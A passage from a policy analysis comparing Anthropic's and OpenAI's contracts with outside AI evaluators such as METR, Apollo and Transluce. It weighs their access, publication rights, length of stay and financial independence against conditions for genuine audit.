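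Developers also need some assurance that reports will be accurate, and new evaluators may misread unfamiliar systems. Anthropic gives this as its reason for requiring its approval for their early reports. A right to comment before publication would deal with most such errors, as it does in public audit. A right of approval also lets the company block an accurate report.

### The agreements and the five conditions

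| Condition | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | The company's consent, which no law requires | The same |
| Procedures | Anthropic chose METR; METR controls its methods and conclusions | OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed a scope with each; its protocols cover disputes and conflicts of interest |
| Continuous presence | Six people on site, under a pledge of "ongoing" access | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce; one training run for METR's first phase |
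| Information rights | Internal systems much as risk assessment staff see them, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records; limited contact with staff and no Slack |
| Dissenting reports | METR publishes without approval and can publicly contest redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions; Transluce cannot publish on models used only internally |

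Evaluations under these contracts produce no official finding from which an expert could dissent. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own account of its risks, which METR has reviewed at Anthropic since 2025. An evaluator who can publish her own assessment of that account can do much of what a dissenter does, although no state body backs her and readers have to find both documents.

In the hypothetical case, METR would have a good chance of discovering the monitoring gap under Anthropic's terms, because its staff could notice that alarms had stopped and ask colleagues why. They could then publish the finding. Under OpenAI's terms, METR could find the gap only if it fell within one of the agreed tasks. METR would see monitoring records for the chosen training run, but perhaps not for the cluster where monitoring failed. Apollo might hear about the gap from an engineer who was not on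 the approved list, but would have to involve the company before discussing it properly.

The length of a stay also matters. If the five-week gap were equally likely to begin at any time of year, a four-month stay would overlap with it about 43% of the time, and a six-week stay about 21%. An assessor who arrived after the gap could still find it in old logs if the company had kept them and her agreement covered them.

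### What a better contract could change

Most of the differences between the two columns of the table are matters of degree, including the size of the teams and Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture. OpenAI could extend Apollo's stay, open Slack to assessors, let them choose whom to interview and widen METR's task to cover other training runs. It could also ask one of the assessors to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic has already granted several of these things by agreement, so the use of a contract cannot explain why OpenAI has not.

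An evaluator's financial independence from AI companies is partly a matter of degree. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free computing on their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive losing a developer's goodwill. A small evaluator that depends on fees would be less likely to. A shared fund, like the one that paid Gujarat's environmental auditors, could give such a group more freedom without any new law, if the developers agreed to contribute.

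Even if OpenAI adopted every term Anthropic has given METR, the arrangement would still depend on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI would choose its examiners and could decline to renew their agreement. Gyges argued in September, before the terms appeared, that METR had no authority at Anthropic that the company could not revoke. A long contract with a penalty for early termination would weaken this objection, but it would not help after the contract ended or at a company that had never signed one.

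Gyges also doubts METR's independence, noting that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Because a developer has little reason to object to an evaluator who is friendly with its staff, a statute could let someone else decide whether such ties disqualify an evaluator, though it would not remove the ties themselves.

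A contract between an AI developer and an outside evaluator such as METR binds only those who sign it, so it cannot compel a cloud company to produce logs and may give no legal protection to an employee who talks to METR. If the developer withholds records, METR can complain publicly or sue, but either would risk the cooperation that the rest of its work depends on. A state inspector can seek a court order without worrying that the company will withdraw its invitation.

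Developers do not have to act on what evaluators find. They could promise to respond within a fixed time, but an evaluator could not fine a developer that broke this promise.

Evaluators may also soften their reports to keep their access, which is hard to observe from outside. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost." More generous terms might increase this pressure, because an evaluator with an office, a laptop and a team of six inside a company has more to lose than one who visits for two days. Examiners would have less reason to fear losing access over an honest report if the law required companies to admit them.
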